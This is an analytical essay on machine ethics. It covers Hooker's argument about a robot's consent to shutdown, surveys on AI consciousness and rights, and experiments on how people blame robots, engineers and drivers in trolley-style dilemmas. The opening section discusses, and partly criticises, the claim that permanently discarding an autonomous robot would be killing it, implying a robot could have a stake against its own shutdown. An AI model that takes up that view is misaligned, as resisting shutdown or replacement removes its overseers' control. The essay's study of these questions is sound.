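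Similar reasoning leads to a duty to respect other agents' autonomy by not interfering with their ethical plans. Suppose the robot mops the floors and does its other chores properly, but smashes the furniture between jobs. Its owner may stop it from smashing the furniture, because that is unethical. But powering it down for repair will also stop it from mopping, which is an ethical plan. Hooker answers that the robot may have a duty to accept the repair, since it cannot do its job otherwise, so a fully autonomous robot would consent, much as people consent to surgery.

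This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hooker says only that the robot "may" have a duty to accept repair. The claim that it "would" consent follows only if the duty exists and nothing outweighs it. The conclusion is also partly a matter of definition. If a robot refused a repair that it ought to accept, Hooker would have to say that it was not fully autonomous, which would do little to help an owner whose sofa it had destroyed.

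Hooker has another way to justify switching off an unwilling robot. A homeowner may tie up a burglar who is wrecking the house if the burglar would rationally do the same in the homeowner's place. By the same reasoning, an owner could switch off the robot if it would switch off someone else's machine that had the same fault.

But the argument about consent covers only shutdowns for repair. The robot consents to a temporary shutdown so that it can go on doing its duties, which a permanent one would prevent. Hooker accepts this and thinks that throwing out an obsolete robot would be killing it, even if it was sometimes defective, as long as it acted ethically at other times. This should worry people who hope that autonomy will make machines easy to switch off.

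It also leads to a growing number of old machines. Hooker considers building robots that die, but doubts that engineers could make a robot clever enough to be autonomous yet unable to repair itself. Hooker thinks immortality might even be an ethical choice for machines, because they would keep their population sustainable and would not oppress people. But the population also depends on manufacturers. If they sell a million robots a year and nobody may scrap one, there will be 50 million after 50 years, however responsible the robots are.

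An obsolete robot might solve this problem by switching itself off to make room for others. That reason seems to pass Hooker's test, since there would be more room if every obsolete robot did the same. The robot would still have to consider any promises it had made and anybody who depended on it.

Another difficulty is that engineers would have given the robot its reasons. White's *Autonomous Reboot* discusses Ryan Tonkens's 2009 objection that a machine following programmed rules is not free in Kant's sense, because its principles come from outside. Hooker replies that nature and society shape people's reasons too. This is a good reply to the claim that programming always rules out autonomy, but a robot's consent to shutdown is a special case, because a company could design the robot to agree to whatever suits the company. The company would then in effect be making an agreement with itself.

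Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, propose that any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, compares designing happily servile AI persons to creating a race of slaves. On this view, a robot's cheerful agreement to be switched off would not show that its designers had treated it well. The objection applies only to robots that are persons, so it does not cover machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

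### What AI researchers think about conscious machines

Whether engineers need to worry about other machines depends partly on whether AI can have experiences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain.

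The median AI researcher thought there was a 1 per cent chance that an AI system already had subjective experience, a 25 per cent chance that one would by 2034, and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent. The two groups disagreed more about what developers should do. The table gives the percentage who agreed with statements about AI systems with subjective experience.

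| Statement | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build them | 17 | 41 |
| Developers should actively try to build them | 41 | 27 |
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 68 | 85 |
| The law should protect them from harm | 57 | 48 |
| They should have "computing rights" | 35 | 49 |
| They should be free from others' control | 29 | 33 |

The researchers were more willing than the public to create such systems, but less willing to grant them computing rights (including maintenance, updates and access to energy). They also favoured legal protection from harm slightly more than the public did, though that difference could be due to chance. The question about safeguards did not specify whom they would protect, so people who agreed may have been thinking only of humans.

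The list of rights did not include a right to stay switched on or to switch oneself off. Computing rights came closest, but a respondent could believe that a conscious machine should receive electricity while running and still think its owner may turn it off.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median answer was 65 per cent among researchers and 67 per cent among the public. Treating either figure as a strict threshold would avoid Schwitzgebel's dilemma too easily, because it would give no weight to a machine with a 60 per cent chance of feeling pain, even though most people take precautions against much smaller risks.

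Only 6.2 per cent of the invited researchers took part. The invitation did not reveal the topic, so people with strong opinions about machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. But 78 per cent of the participants worked in academia and fewer than a fifth in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to the opinions of people who build products. AI has also advanced considerably since May 2024, and some participants may have changed their minds.

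### Studies that come close

Several experiments have tested whether people are willing to switch off a robot. In one, a Nao robot, the model that the Andersons programmed, begged some participants not to switch it off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* reports that 13 people refused, while 30 others took twice as long on average as people whose robot said nothing. In a similar experiment in 2007, a scientist insisted that participants switch off a talking, cat-like robot, and all of them eventually did.

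People can also become upset when somebody else destroys a robot. *It was Tragic* (2025) describes the reaction to hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked across several countries until vandals destroyed it. Many people felt attached to it and considered its destruction morally wrong. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), participants rated whether it would be wrong to let a perfectly humanlike robot die when its death was avoidable, but they did not consider whether the robot could choose to die.

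*Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* reports an experiment in which 1,163 people judged how wrong it would be to harm artificial entities that differed in 11 features. All 11 affected the answers, but the abilities to express emotions and to make moral judgements mattered most. Another feature was how much the entity tried to avoid damage. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) explains that the researchers expected this to increase people's concern. A robot that sacrificed itself might therefore gain sympathy for its moral judgement but lose some for failing to protect itself.

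None of these experiments tested engineers or asked when a machine may end itself. A researcher could do both by giving engineers the story of the delivery robot and the canal, and randomly varying whether the robot drives into the water to save a child, because the robot is dangerous, or because it no longer wants to exist. The researcher should ask separately whether the robot may do this and whether an engineer may build it to do this, because some engineers might think that a machine with interests of its own may end its life, but that nobody should build a machine that could want to.

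## Is a machine judged like a person, and are its programmers judged like the machine?

People usually want a machine to make the same choice in an emergency that they would want from a person. They are less consistent about blame, and in several experiments they judged a machine's choice more harshly than the same choice by a person. In one experiment, fewer people approved of killing one person to save four when the story mentioned the engineers who had programmed the machine.

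Members of the public took part in all of these experiments, so the results can show how the public judges machines and their engineers, but not how engineers judge machines.

### The runaway mine train

In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and colleagues set a version of the trolley problem in a coal mine. In their story, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" notices that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill them. If the repairman or robot switches it to a side rail, the four will survive, but the train will kill a miner working there.

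After learning what the repairman or robot had decided, participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame he or it deserved. Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that 49 per cent thought it was wrong for the human to switch the train, but 13 per cent thought it was wrong for the robot. When the train stayed on its track, 15 per cent thought the human had acted wrongly and 30 per cent thought the robot had. Malle and colleagues concluded that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four.

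Participants gave the human an average of 60 points of blame for switching the train and 12 for doing nothing, and the robot 40 and 29. They therefore blamed the robot slightly more for switching than for doing nothing, although fewer of them thought switching was wrong.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz describe three further experiments, published in 2016, that added drawings to the story. The table shows how many more points of blame participants gave for sacrificing the one miner than for doing nothing. A negative number means they gave more blame for doing nothing. Where there were drawings, the figures are for a robot that looked mechanical.

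| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48 | 11 |
| 2016, first | 20 | −7 |
| 2016, second | 18 | 13 |
| 2016, third, text only | 31 | 0 |
| 2016, third, with a drawing | 18 | −5 |

In every row, making the sacrifice added less blame for the robot than for the human. But the difference was only five points in the second experiment of 2016, the largest of the three, with 941 participants. Malle and Scheutz call this result a failure to replicate. They also found no reliable difference between the human and the mechanical robot in how many people called either decision wrong.

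Some participants saw a humanoid robot instead. In the first of the 2016 experiments, they gave this robot about ten points more blame for switching the train than for doing nothing. Participants also blamed the human more for switching, by a larger margin. Malle and Scheutz concluded that people judge a humanoid robot much as they judge a person. The evidence for this is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two robots about one time in nine. Participants also judged an AI with no body much as they judged the human, which is hard to explain if looking human is what matters.

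The averages hide another disagreement, over whether to blame a machine at all. In the first experiment, 35.5 per cent of participants rejected the idea of blaming an artificial agent, and many of them set the scale to zero. If a third of participants give a robot no blame and the rest give it 45 points, the average is 30, although nobody chose a number near that.

Later research has overturned part of the 2015 result. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarises thirteen studies that Malle, Scheutz and colleagues published in 2025. Participants held humans and robots to similar standards about what to do, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. A 2021 comparison of Japan and the United States also found that people in both countries judged a robot more negatively than a human for inaction. Perhaps people excuse the repairman because they can imagine being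 unable to kill the miner themselves, but see no reason why a robot should hesitate.

Scheutz and Malle also gave 199 people a version of the story in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so his death is the means of saving the others. Participants called the sacrifice wrong more often than doing nothing (36 per cent against 16 per cent), and it made no difference whether a human or a robot had decided. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people apply the same standard to humans and robots when the killing is a means to an end.

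A simpler explanation is the wording. This version described the decision as directing the train "toward the single miner", and in the first experiment of 2016 that phrase was enough to remove the difference in blame even when the death was a side effect. Readers who have just pictured the victim may care less about whether a person or a machine is at the switch.

### When the story mentions the engineers

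Chen and Xie used the same mine train scenario to study judgements of how a person should act, how a machine should act in the same situation, and how an engineer should program a machine to act. The answers could differ because a repairman has a few seconds to decide and will probably never face the choice again, while an engineer may have months and may be deciding for every robot the company sells.

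In August 2025 Chen and Xie recruited 1,002 American adults, using quotas to roughly match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. A repairman was at the switch in the first version, and a robot was at the switch in the other three. The third and fourth added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Participants judged the robot in the third version, and in the fourth they judged the engineers for programming it to direct the train at the single miner. The table gives the percentage who thought the sacrifice was permissible and the percentage who thought it should happen.

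| At the switch | Participants judged | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | Repairman | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Robot | Robot | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Robot programmed by engineers | Robot | 61.8 | 68.3 |
| Robot programmed by engineers | Engineers | 62.9 | 65.3 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For the four versions together, the p-value was 0.034 for "permissible" and 0.006 for "should". The next table compares the versions in pairs, giving each difference in percentage points with its p-value in brackets.

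| Comparison | Permissible | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman and robot | 0.1 (0.988) | 5.6 (0.143) |
| Robot and programmed robot | 9.2 (0.029) | 10.4 (0.008) |
| Robot and engineers | 8.1 (0.053) | 13.4 (0.001) |
| Repairman and programmed robot | 9.3 (0.027) | 4.8 (0.233) |
| Repairman and engineers | 8.2 (0.050) | 7.8 (0.058) |

Chen and Xie conclude that people judge a repairman and a robot in much the same way, but that their judgments become markedly more deontological once they can see that humans designed the robot's behaviour.

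The second conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The engineers differ from the repairman by about eight points on both questions, with p-values right at the usual threshold of 0.05, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to 16 points. The table also contains ten comparisons, and making more comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A strict correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005, and only the 13.4-point difference between the robot and the engineers remains significant.

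The experiment also provides no evidence that people judge engineers differently from the robot they programmed. Responses to those two versions differ by only 1.1 points on "permissible" and 3.0 on "should", which chance could easily produce with about 250 people in each group. Mentioning the engineers seems to reduce approval, whether the question is about them or the robot. The idea of a third target implies that the public has a separate standard for engineers, and these results make that doubtful.

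The experiment also doesn't establish that people hold the repairman and the robot to the same standard. The robot was 5.6 points ahead on "should", and the data are compatible with a true difference of 13 points.

Most participants approved of the sacrifice in every version. Even in the fourth, almost two-thirds thought the engineers should program the robot to kill one miner and save four. An engineer who read only that people become "more deontological" might wrongly conclude that the public would reject such a program.

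Chen and Xie suggest that approval may have dropped because people dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or because they object to giving a machine this kind of decision at all. Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two, and an AI model sorted these explanations by theme. The objection that robots are not moral agents appeared in 12.4 per cent of explanations about the programmed robot, 7.6 per cent about the robot whose engineers the story did not mention, and 5.6 per cent about the engineers. Objections to delegating the decision may therefore help explain the result for the programmed robot, but they do not explain the result for the engineers.

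Some participants may have doubted that engineers could make the robot reliable. A robot that mistook an empty train for a full one would kill a miner and save nobody. The story left out whether the engineers had written a rule or trained the robot on examples, and people might trust one method more than the other.

Of the 1,002 participants, 89 thought the sacrifice was impermissible but should happen anyway. Chen and Xie suggest that these people felt obliged to save the four but still regarded the killing as forbidden. Others may have taken "permissible" to mean something like "within the rules of the mine".

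These findings come from one story and one country. Someone who would let engineers program a robot to switch a train might still object to a car that swerves onto the pavement, as eight of the Basel experts did. Chen and Xie found no sign that participants' knowledge of AI changed the effect, but using AI or taking a course in it is very different from designing a machine that could kill someone. Many of the Basel experts believed that a car's designers make its decisions, so they might think of the engineers even when reading the version that doesn't mention them. Nobody has yet given the four versions to engineers.

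### Two drunk boaters and a fisherman

In the mine dilemma, a robot can avoid deliberately killing someone only by doing nothing. If people dislike robots that stand idle, they will therefore seem to want utilitarian robots. *Innocence over utilitarianism* avoids this problem by using scenarios in which the robot has to act whichever option it chooses.

In a hypothetical scenario, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the water. A lifeguard, either a human or a robot, has time to rescue the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not both. Seven of the eight studies were experiments, and the other was a web survey run with Finland's public broadcaster.

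In the first experiment, 216 Finnish-speaking adults rated their approval of the decision from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the robot about one point higher when it rescued the fisherman than when it rescued the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. The participants therefore preferred the robot's decision that saved fewer people, the opposite of what the 2015 mine-train experiment would suggest.

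About 19,000 people answered each question in the web survey. They gave the robot an average of 6.32 out of 7 for rescuing the fisherman and 2.94 for rescuing the two drunk motorboaters. When an engine fault had caused the crash and nobody was drunk, the averages were 4.93 for rescuing the fisherman and 5.10 for rescuing the motorboaters. Respondents cared much more about who had caused the accident than about saving an extra life. But they rated only a robot, and they might have judged a human lifeguard the same way.

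Later experiments varied who was drunk. People rated the robot lifeguard furthest below the human one for rescuing one drunk fisherman and leaving two sober motorboaters to drown. The gap in acceptability was 0.69 points in an English-language experiment and 0.76 in a Czech one. When both parties were equally responsible for the crash, people rated the robot about half a point lower than the human for rescuing one person instead of two, but rated them about equally for rescuing the two.

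People therefore seem to judge a robot more harshly than a human mainly when it makes the choice they think is worse. The researchers combined the experiments and estimated that people rated a robot 0.29 standard deviations lower than a human for rescuing the guilty, but only 0.06 lower for rescuing the innocent. (A standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.29 is a fairly small effect.) The 0.06 difference could be due to chance.

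These studies' findings on robots that resemble people also conflict with those of the mine-train experiments. Participants judged an android more harshly than a human for rescuing the motorboaters, whether or not the story gave it human-like intelligence, but they judged a floating drone more harshly only if it had that intelligence. In the mine-train experiments, a human-like appearance had seemed to bring judgements of the robot closer to those of the repairman. The conflict may come from the methods, since the mine-train participants saw drawings and rated blame, while the Finnish participants read descriptions and rated approval. Neither effect is strong enough for a designer to rely on when deciding whether to make a robot look human.

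### Drivers and driverless cars

People also judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver, in this case seemingly regardless of which choice the car makes. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), researchers in Düsseldorf described a vehicle that could either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the choice from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

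In the first experiment, with 360 people, the human driver received an average rating of 3.64 and the autonomous car 3.18. In the second, with 755 people, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. Participants gave higher ratings to choices that saved more lives, whether a human or a car made them. There were a few small signs in the first experiment that participants judged the car by more utilitarian standards, but these did not reappear in the second.

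The second experiment included another autonomous car, controlled by an "intelligent driving system" called Alina. This car received an average of 3.11, which closed nearly half of the gap between the ordinary autonomous car and the human (0.25 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.47). It is a little worrying that a name can change judgments this much, because it did not make the car any safer.

The researchers interpret the gap as a general bias in favour of human drivers, but the human and the car did not face quite the same choice. Many people admire a driver who gives up their own life by hitting the obstacle, and excuse one who hits the pedestrians to survive. The car has no life to give up or protect. Someone could therefore rate the human higher in both cases without being prejudiced against machines. A fairer comparison would be with a person steering the car by remote control, who would be in no danger either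 way.

This difference may also explain why the mine-train studies did not find the same general gap. The repairman in those studies is not in danger, so he deserves no credit for courage and cannot claim self-defence.

### Should the machine be deciding at all?

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked whether machines should make moral decisions at all, rather than which decisions they should make. Across nine studies, participants generally thought they should not.

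In one study, participants read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car. They rated how permissible this was from 1 to 5, averaging 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program. In another study, either a state committee or a computer decided which prisoners to release on parole. The average ratings were 3.42 for the committee and 1.80 for the computer.

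Bigman and Gray ran other studies in which the human and the machine made the same decision with the same result, to test whether people prefer human decision-makers only because they expect machines to decide worse. In one, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5 per cent chance of killing him. The doctors cannot reach his parents. Either a human doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the child dies. Participants gave the doctor 2.81 for permissibility and the computer 1.91. Participants still preferred humans in studies where the decision turned out well.

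Some of these comparisons favoured the human. The surgery story described the doctor as having a great capacity for compassion and the computer as "totally lacking" in it. The parole study left out these descriptions, but it compared a single computer with a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. People might also prefer such a committee to a single human judge.

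Bigman and Gray think people object partly because they believe machines cannot fully think or feel. In the parole study, participants' lower ratings of the machine's mind statistically accounted for part of the difference in permissibility. But participants who already disliked the computer may have rated its mind lower for that reason. A later study tested the idea more directly by making a machine seem more capable of feeling, but this did not reduce the aversion. Limiting the machine to giving advice did reduce it. Emphasising the machine's expertise also reduced the aversion, but only when its advantage over the human was very obvious.

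These results are compatible with those from the mine. People can oppose putting a robot in charge of the switch and still think that a robot in charge of it should save the four miners. Similarly, a patient may not want a first-year medical student to operate, but if an artery bursts while the student is operating, the patient will want the student to stop the bleeding. A company that asked customers only what its robot should do might never learn that they did not want the robot to decide.

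### A pilot, a general and a war crime

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that nobody could justly take the blame. In his view, people are responsible only for what they can control, and neither the programmer nor the commander fully controls a machine that learns and makes its own decisions. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the machine would be pointless, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

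The comparison with parents does not fit the commander well, since a commander chooses to send the machine into battle. Suppose the commander knows that such aircraft attack people they should spare on one mission in 500. Nobody can predict which mission, but a commander who orders 1,000 missions should expect about two such attacks and is responsible for accepting them. Sparrow's argument is stronger if nobody could have foreseen that the aircraft would make such attacks.

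In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example into an experiment and analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2, which is "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

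Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Even so, the AI's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. Many people were evidently willing to hold a machine responsible, although most philosophers think this makes no sense.

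Participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations in each country. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and the general together hardly changed. Participants therefore seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general, rather than leaving the gap that Sparrow described.

Kneer and Christen write at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. This appears to contradict their finding that people held the general more responsible when he sent the AI. They may mean that the general who sent EMEX2 was still held less responsible than Woods was for dropping the bombs himself. If so, a government could reduce the blame any one person receives by replacing its pilots with machines.

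The philosopher John Danaher worries about a related problem, the retribution gap. If people want to punish somebody and nobody deserves it, they may punish an engineer who took every reasonable precaution. A manufacturer could also encourage them to blame the machine and overlook a careless engineer or executive. Kneer and Christen regard their results as support for Danaher. But they asked about responsibility, not punishment, and someone can hold a general responsible without wanting the general punished.

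Other military experiments produced different patterns of blame. In the Dutch drone study, civilians blamed the autonomous drone more than the human-operated one, but they were rating the drone itself, while Kneer and Christen asked specifically about the human pilot. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes a 2019 experiment in which a human pilot or an AI received an order to launch a missile that might kill bystanders. People blamed the human more for disobeying than for obeying, and blamed the AI equally for both. In the mine, by contrast, people blamed the human repairman less for doing nothing than for switching the train, but he, unlike the pilot, had no order to act.

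Kneer and Christen did not ask about the engineers who built EMEX2, so their experiment cannot show how much of the responsibility people would have given those engineers. Some people think of the engineers without prompting. Malle and Scheutz report that in the mine-train studies before 2016, between 25 and 35 per cent of participants either denied that the robot could make moral decisions or held its programmers responsible. Roboticists may judge designers at least as severely, since most of those surveyed in 2007 would have held the designer of an autonomous military robot significantly responsible for its mistakes.

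## Do people's judgements follow an ethical theory?

Few people's judgements seem to follow a single ethical theory. People can pick the option that researchers label "utilitarian" or "deontological" for different reasons, and their answers change from one scenario to the next. Most of the evidence comes from students, online volunteers and ethicists. The main evidence about people who program machines is the theories they have put into software, which don't reliably show what they believe.

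### One choice, three reasons

Suppose a driverless forklift loses its brakes. If it stays in its marked lane, it will kill one worker, and if it leaves the lane, it will kill two. Three imaginary engineers, Ruth, Carl and Lena, all want it to stay. Ruth believes that a vehicle must never leave its lane. Carl wants as few deaths as possible. The company's lawyers have told Lena that a court would hold the company liable for deaths outside the lane but not inside it.

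A researcher could tell the engineers apart by changing the number of workers in the lane and then the law.

| Case | Ruth | Carl | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker in the lane, two outside | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Three workers in the lane, two outside | Stay | Leave | Stay |
| The same, but the company is liable for every death | Stay | Leave | Leave |

An experimenter would call Lena's answer deontological with three workers in the lane, and utilitarian after the law changes. But she is thinking about a court, not a duty, when she gives the first answer, and her only aim in both cases is to protect the company.

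Experts also mix their reasons. One vehicle expert quoted by Milford and colleagues leaned towards saving a school bus, especially from "a company PR perspective", while others avoided groups because groups are harder to predict. Someone who recorded only their choices would count them all as utilitarians.

### What a "utilitarian" answer measures

A true utilitarian sacrifices one person to save five because they care equally about everybody's welfare. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary people do so for the same reason. It gave 194 Americans four dilemmas, including one in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger in front of it. Participants also judged misconduct at work, such as an executive padding an expense account by $3,000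 a year, and filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

People who accepted more of the sacrifices were also more lenient about the misconduct (a correlation of 0.25) and scored higher for psychopathy (0.29). Both correlations are weak. Differences in psychopathy accounted for only about 8 per cent (0.29 squared) of the differences in answers about the sacrifices, and many people without psychopathic traits would push the stranger.

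A bigger problem with the label "utilitarian" is a lack of impartial concern. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* reports that people who accepted more sacrifices were no more willing than others, and sometimes less willing, to donate to poor countries or to treat foreigners like compatriots. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that egoists, like utilitarians, reject many moral rules. It also cites evidence that people's answers depend on whether the victims are compatriots or relatives, which would not matter to someone who valued every life equally.

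Defenders of the label reply that these studies confuse caring about outcomes with not minding harm. Researchers try to separate the two with a method called process dissociation, which uses two versions of each dilemma. In one, the harm saves many people, and in the other it achieves much less.

Suppose Nadia rejects the harm in 60 per cent of the cases where it would save many people and in 90 per cent of the cases where it would achieve little. Omar rejects it in 10 and 40 per cent, respectively. A study that used only the usual dilemmas, in which the harm saves many people, would find that Omar gives utilitarian answers 90 per cent of the time and Nadia 40 per cent.

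Nadia and Omar each reject harm 30 percentage points less often when it produces the better outcome, so each gets a utilitarian score of 0.30. The deontological score is how often a person rejects that beneficial harm, divided by one minus the utilitarian score. This gives 0.60 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.86 for Nadia and 0.10 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.14 for Omar. Omar responds no more strongly than Nadia to the number of lives saved, but he objects less to harming people.

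Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* and concluded that such judgements reflect genuine moral concern in both philosophers and ordinary people. Both sides may be right, because someone can care about the five people on the track and care little about strangers abroad. But Conway et al. (2024) warn in *Is it fair to kill one to save five* that the scores describe patterns of answers, not philosophical commitments.

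Philosophers' answers do match their theories to some extent. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* reports that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists accept sacrifices more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists do. But people can accept a sacrifice for other reasons, so those who wanted a robot to kill one miner and save four aren't necessarily consequentialists.

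### Dilemmas with industrial robots

If people had a fixed ethical theory, they should apply it in much the same way from one dilemma to the next. Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch gave 222 people eight dilemmas set in a factory (*How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, 2023). The participants' average age was 26, and most were probably students.

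The dilemmas covered four levels of closeness between worker and robot. The two worked on separate tasks in separate areas, shared a task without touching, handed parts to each other, or handled the same part together. Each level had one dilemma about death and one about injury. In one dilemma, a robot leaves its area and heads for five colleagues at a life-threatening speed. The participant is too light to stop it but could do so by pushing a bulkier colleague into its path, which would kill that colleague. Participants predicted their own behaviour, rather than judging what a robot should do, on a four-point scale from "yes" to "no".

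Answers were more utilitarian when people faced injury instead of death, and generally when they worked more closely with the robot. Both effects were large. Eich and colleagues measured them with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers associated with one factor after setting aside the effects of the others. It was 0.41 for death or injury and 0.23 for closeness.

The two factors also interacted. When worker and robot handed parts to each other, participants gave deontological answers to the dilemma about death and utilitarian answers to the one about injury. Eich and colleagues report an effect size of 0.95 for this interaction, which would be enormous, but the decimal point appears to be misplaced. Their test statistic of 23.26, with 1 and 221 degrees of freedom, implies an effect size of 23.26 ÷ (23.26 + 221) ≈ 0.095.

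A person who answers differently about death and injury may still follow a fixed principle. For example, they might believe that killing an innocent person is always wrong, but that breaking one person's arm is acceptable if it saves five others from the same injury. A researcher would call this person a deontologist after asking only about death, but a utilitarian after asking only about injury.

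It is harder to think of a principle that would make closeness to the robot matter, since the colleague dies either way. Eich and colleagues suggest that people may imitate the robot's unemotional reasoning or shift responsibility onto it, but they tested neither idea. They also rely on the theory that deontological answers come from quick emotional reactions and utilitarian ones from slow deliberation. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* disputes this theory, partly because the slowest answers in some experiments came from people who refused to make the sacrifice.

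The effect of closeness may not be real. Each combination of closeness and harm had only one story, so any other difference between the stories could have changed the answers. Everyone also read the stories in the same order, from the least close collaboration to the closest, and may have become more willing to sacrifice colleagues as they read.

Eich and colleagues' results suggest that people's moral judgements are not very consistent. Their eight dilemmas make 28 pairs, and answers were significantly correlated in only five of them. With 222 participants, even a correlation of about 0.13 would normally be significant, so knowing how somebody answered one dilemma was usually little help in predicting how they would answer another. This may be partly because a single question is a crude measure, but the result still makes it hard to justify calling a participant "a utilitarian". It also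 weakens Eich and colleagues' reason for doubting that the order mattered, which was that other research has found moral judgements to be very consistent.

People's answers may also depend on which of their roles they have in mind. According to *When You Think of and Identify Yourself as a Nurse*, people who think of themselves as nurses become more deontological and less utilitarian. An engineer might likewise answer differently as an employee than as a parent.

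### How 50 ethicists sorted 45 statements

Specialists in AI ethics know the theories well, but they disagree about whether to build ethics into machines at all. Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues studied their opinions with Q-methodology in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (2021). They invited 277 scholars who had published on AI ethics, and 50 completed the study. Some may also build machines, but Martinho and colleagues did not select them for that.

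The researchers collected 203 statements from 61 scientific and popular articles and reduced them to 45. Each participant placed all 45 on a grid with 11 columns, from −5 (strongest disagreement) to 5 (strongest agreement). The grid had few spaces at the ends and many in the middle, so participants had to decide which statements mattered most to them. Scores are therefore relative, because someone who agreed with every statement would still have had to put some at −5. Participants could also explain their most extreme choices.

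The next step was to find people who had sorted the statements in similar ways. Suppose Priya gives five statements the scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, while Tom gives them 1, 2, 0, −2 and −1. Multiplying their scores for each statement and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8. Each person's squared scores add up to 10, and dividing 8 by 10 gives a correlation of 0.8, so they largely agree. If Lea reverses Priya's order, her correlation with Priya is −1.

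A computer program used such correlations among all 50 participants to find a few typical ways of sorting the statements. Martinho and colleagues settled on five, which they interpreted with the help of the participants' comments:

- **The way forward** (13 people): moral machines are unavoidable and will help people understand morality.
- **Ethical verification** (9 people): machines don't need morality of their own, but people should check that they are transparent, accountable and predictable.
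- **Human values** (8 people): machines need human values and some doubt about morality, or they could threaten humanity's existence.
- **Human exceptionalism** (9 people): machines cannot be moral agents because they lack understanding and free will.
- **Machine objectivism** (3 people): logical machines will be better moral agents than humans.

The other eight participants did not clearly belong to any one group. The table gives each group's typical scores for some of the statements, taken from the supplement to *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*.

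| Statement, shortened | Way forward | Verification | Human values | Exceptionalism | Objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm | −4 | 5 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| We need safe, law-abiding machines, not full ethical agents | −3 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −3 |
| Machines should be uncertain about morality | −5 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| Logic is the ideal way to encode ethics | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
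| Machines should use society's preferences in dilemmas | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Ross's duties should be the basis for machine ethics | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Machines should have a virtue-ethical framework | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The groups disagreed most about whether a computer can do ethics. One participant argued that at least one ethical system is computable, because classical utilitarianism requires a calculation. That is true, but it would satisfy only people who think utilitarianism is correct. The two groups most in favour of moral machines on other grounds, "the way forward" and "human values", disagreed sharply about whether a machine should be sure of its principles. A self-driving car that was unsure of its principles might hesitate or ask for help, while one that was sure might act decisively on a mistake.

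No group ranked any particular theory highly. Scores ranged from −1 to 1 for virtue ethics and from −3 to 0 for the duties of W. D. Ross, a philosopher whose theory works much like the one in the Andersons' robot. But none of the 45 statements proposed that machines should be utilitarian, so the study could not establish which theory these scholars liked best.

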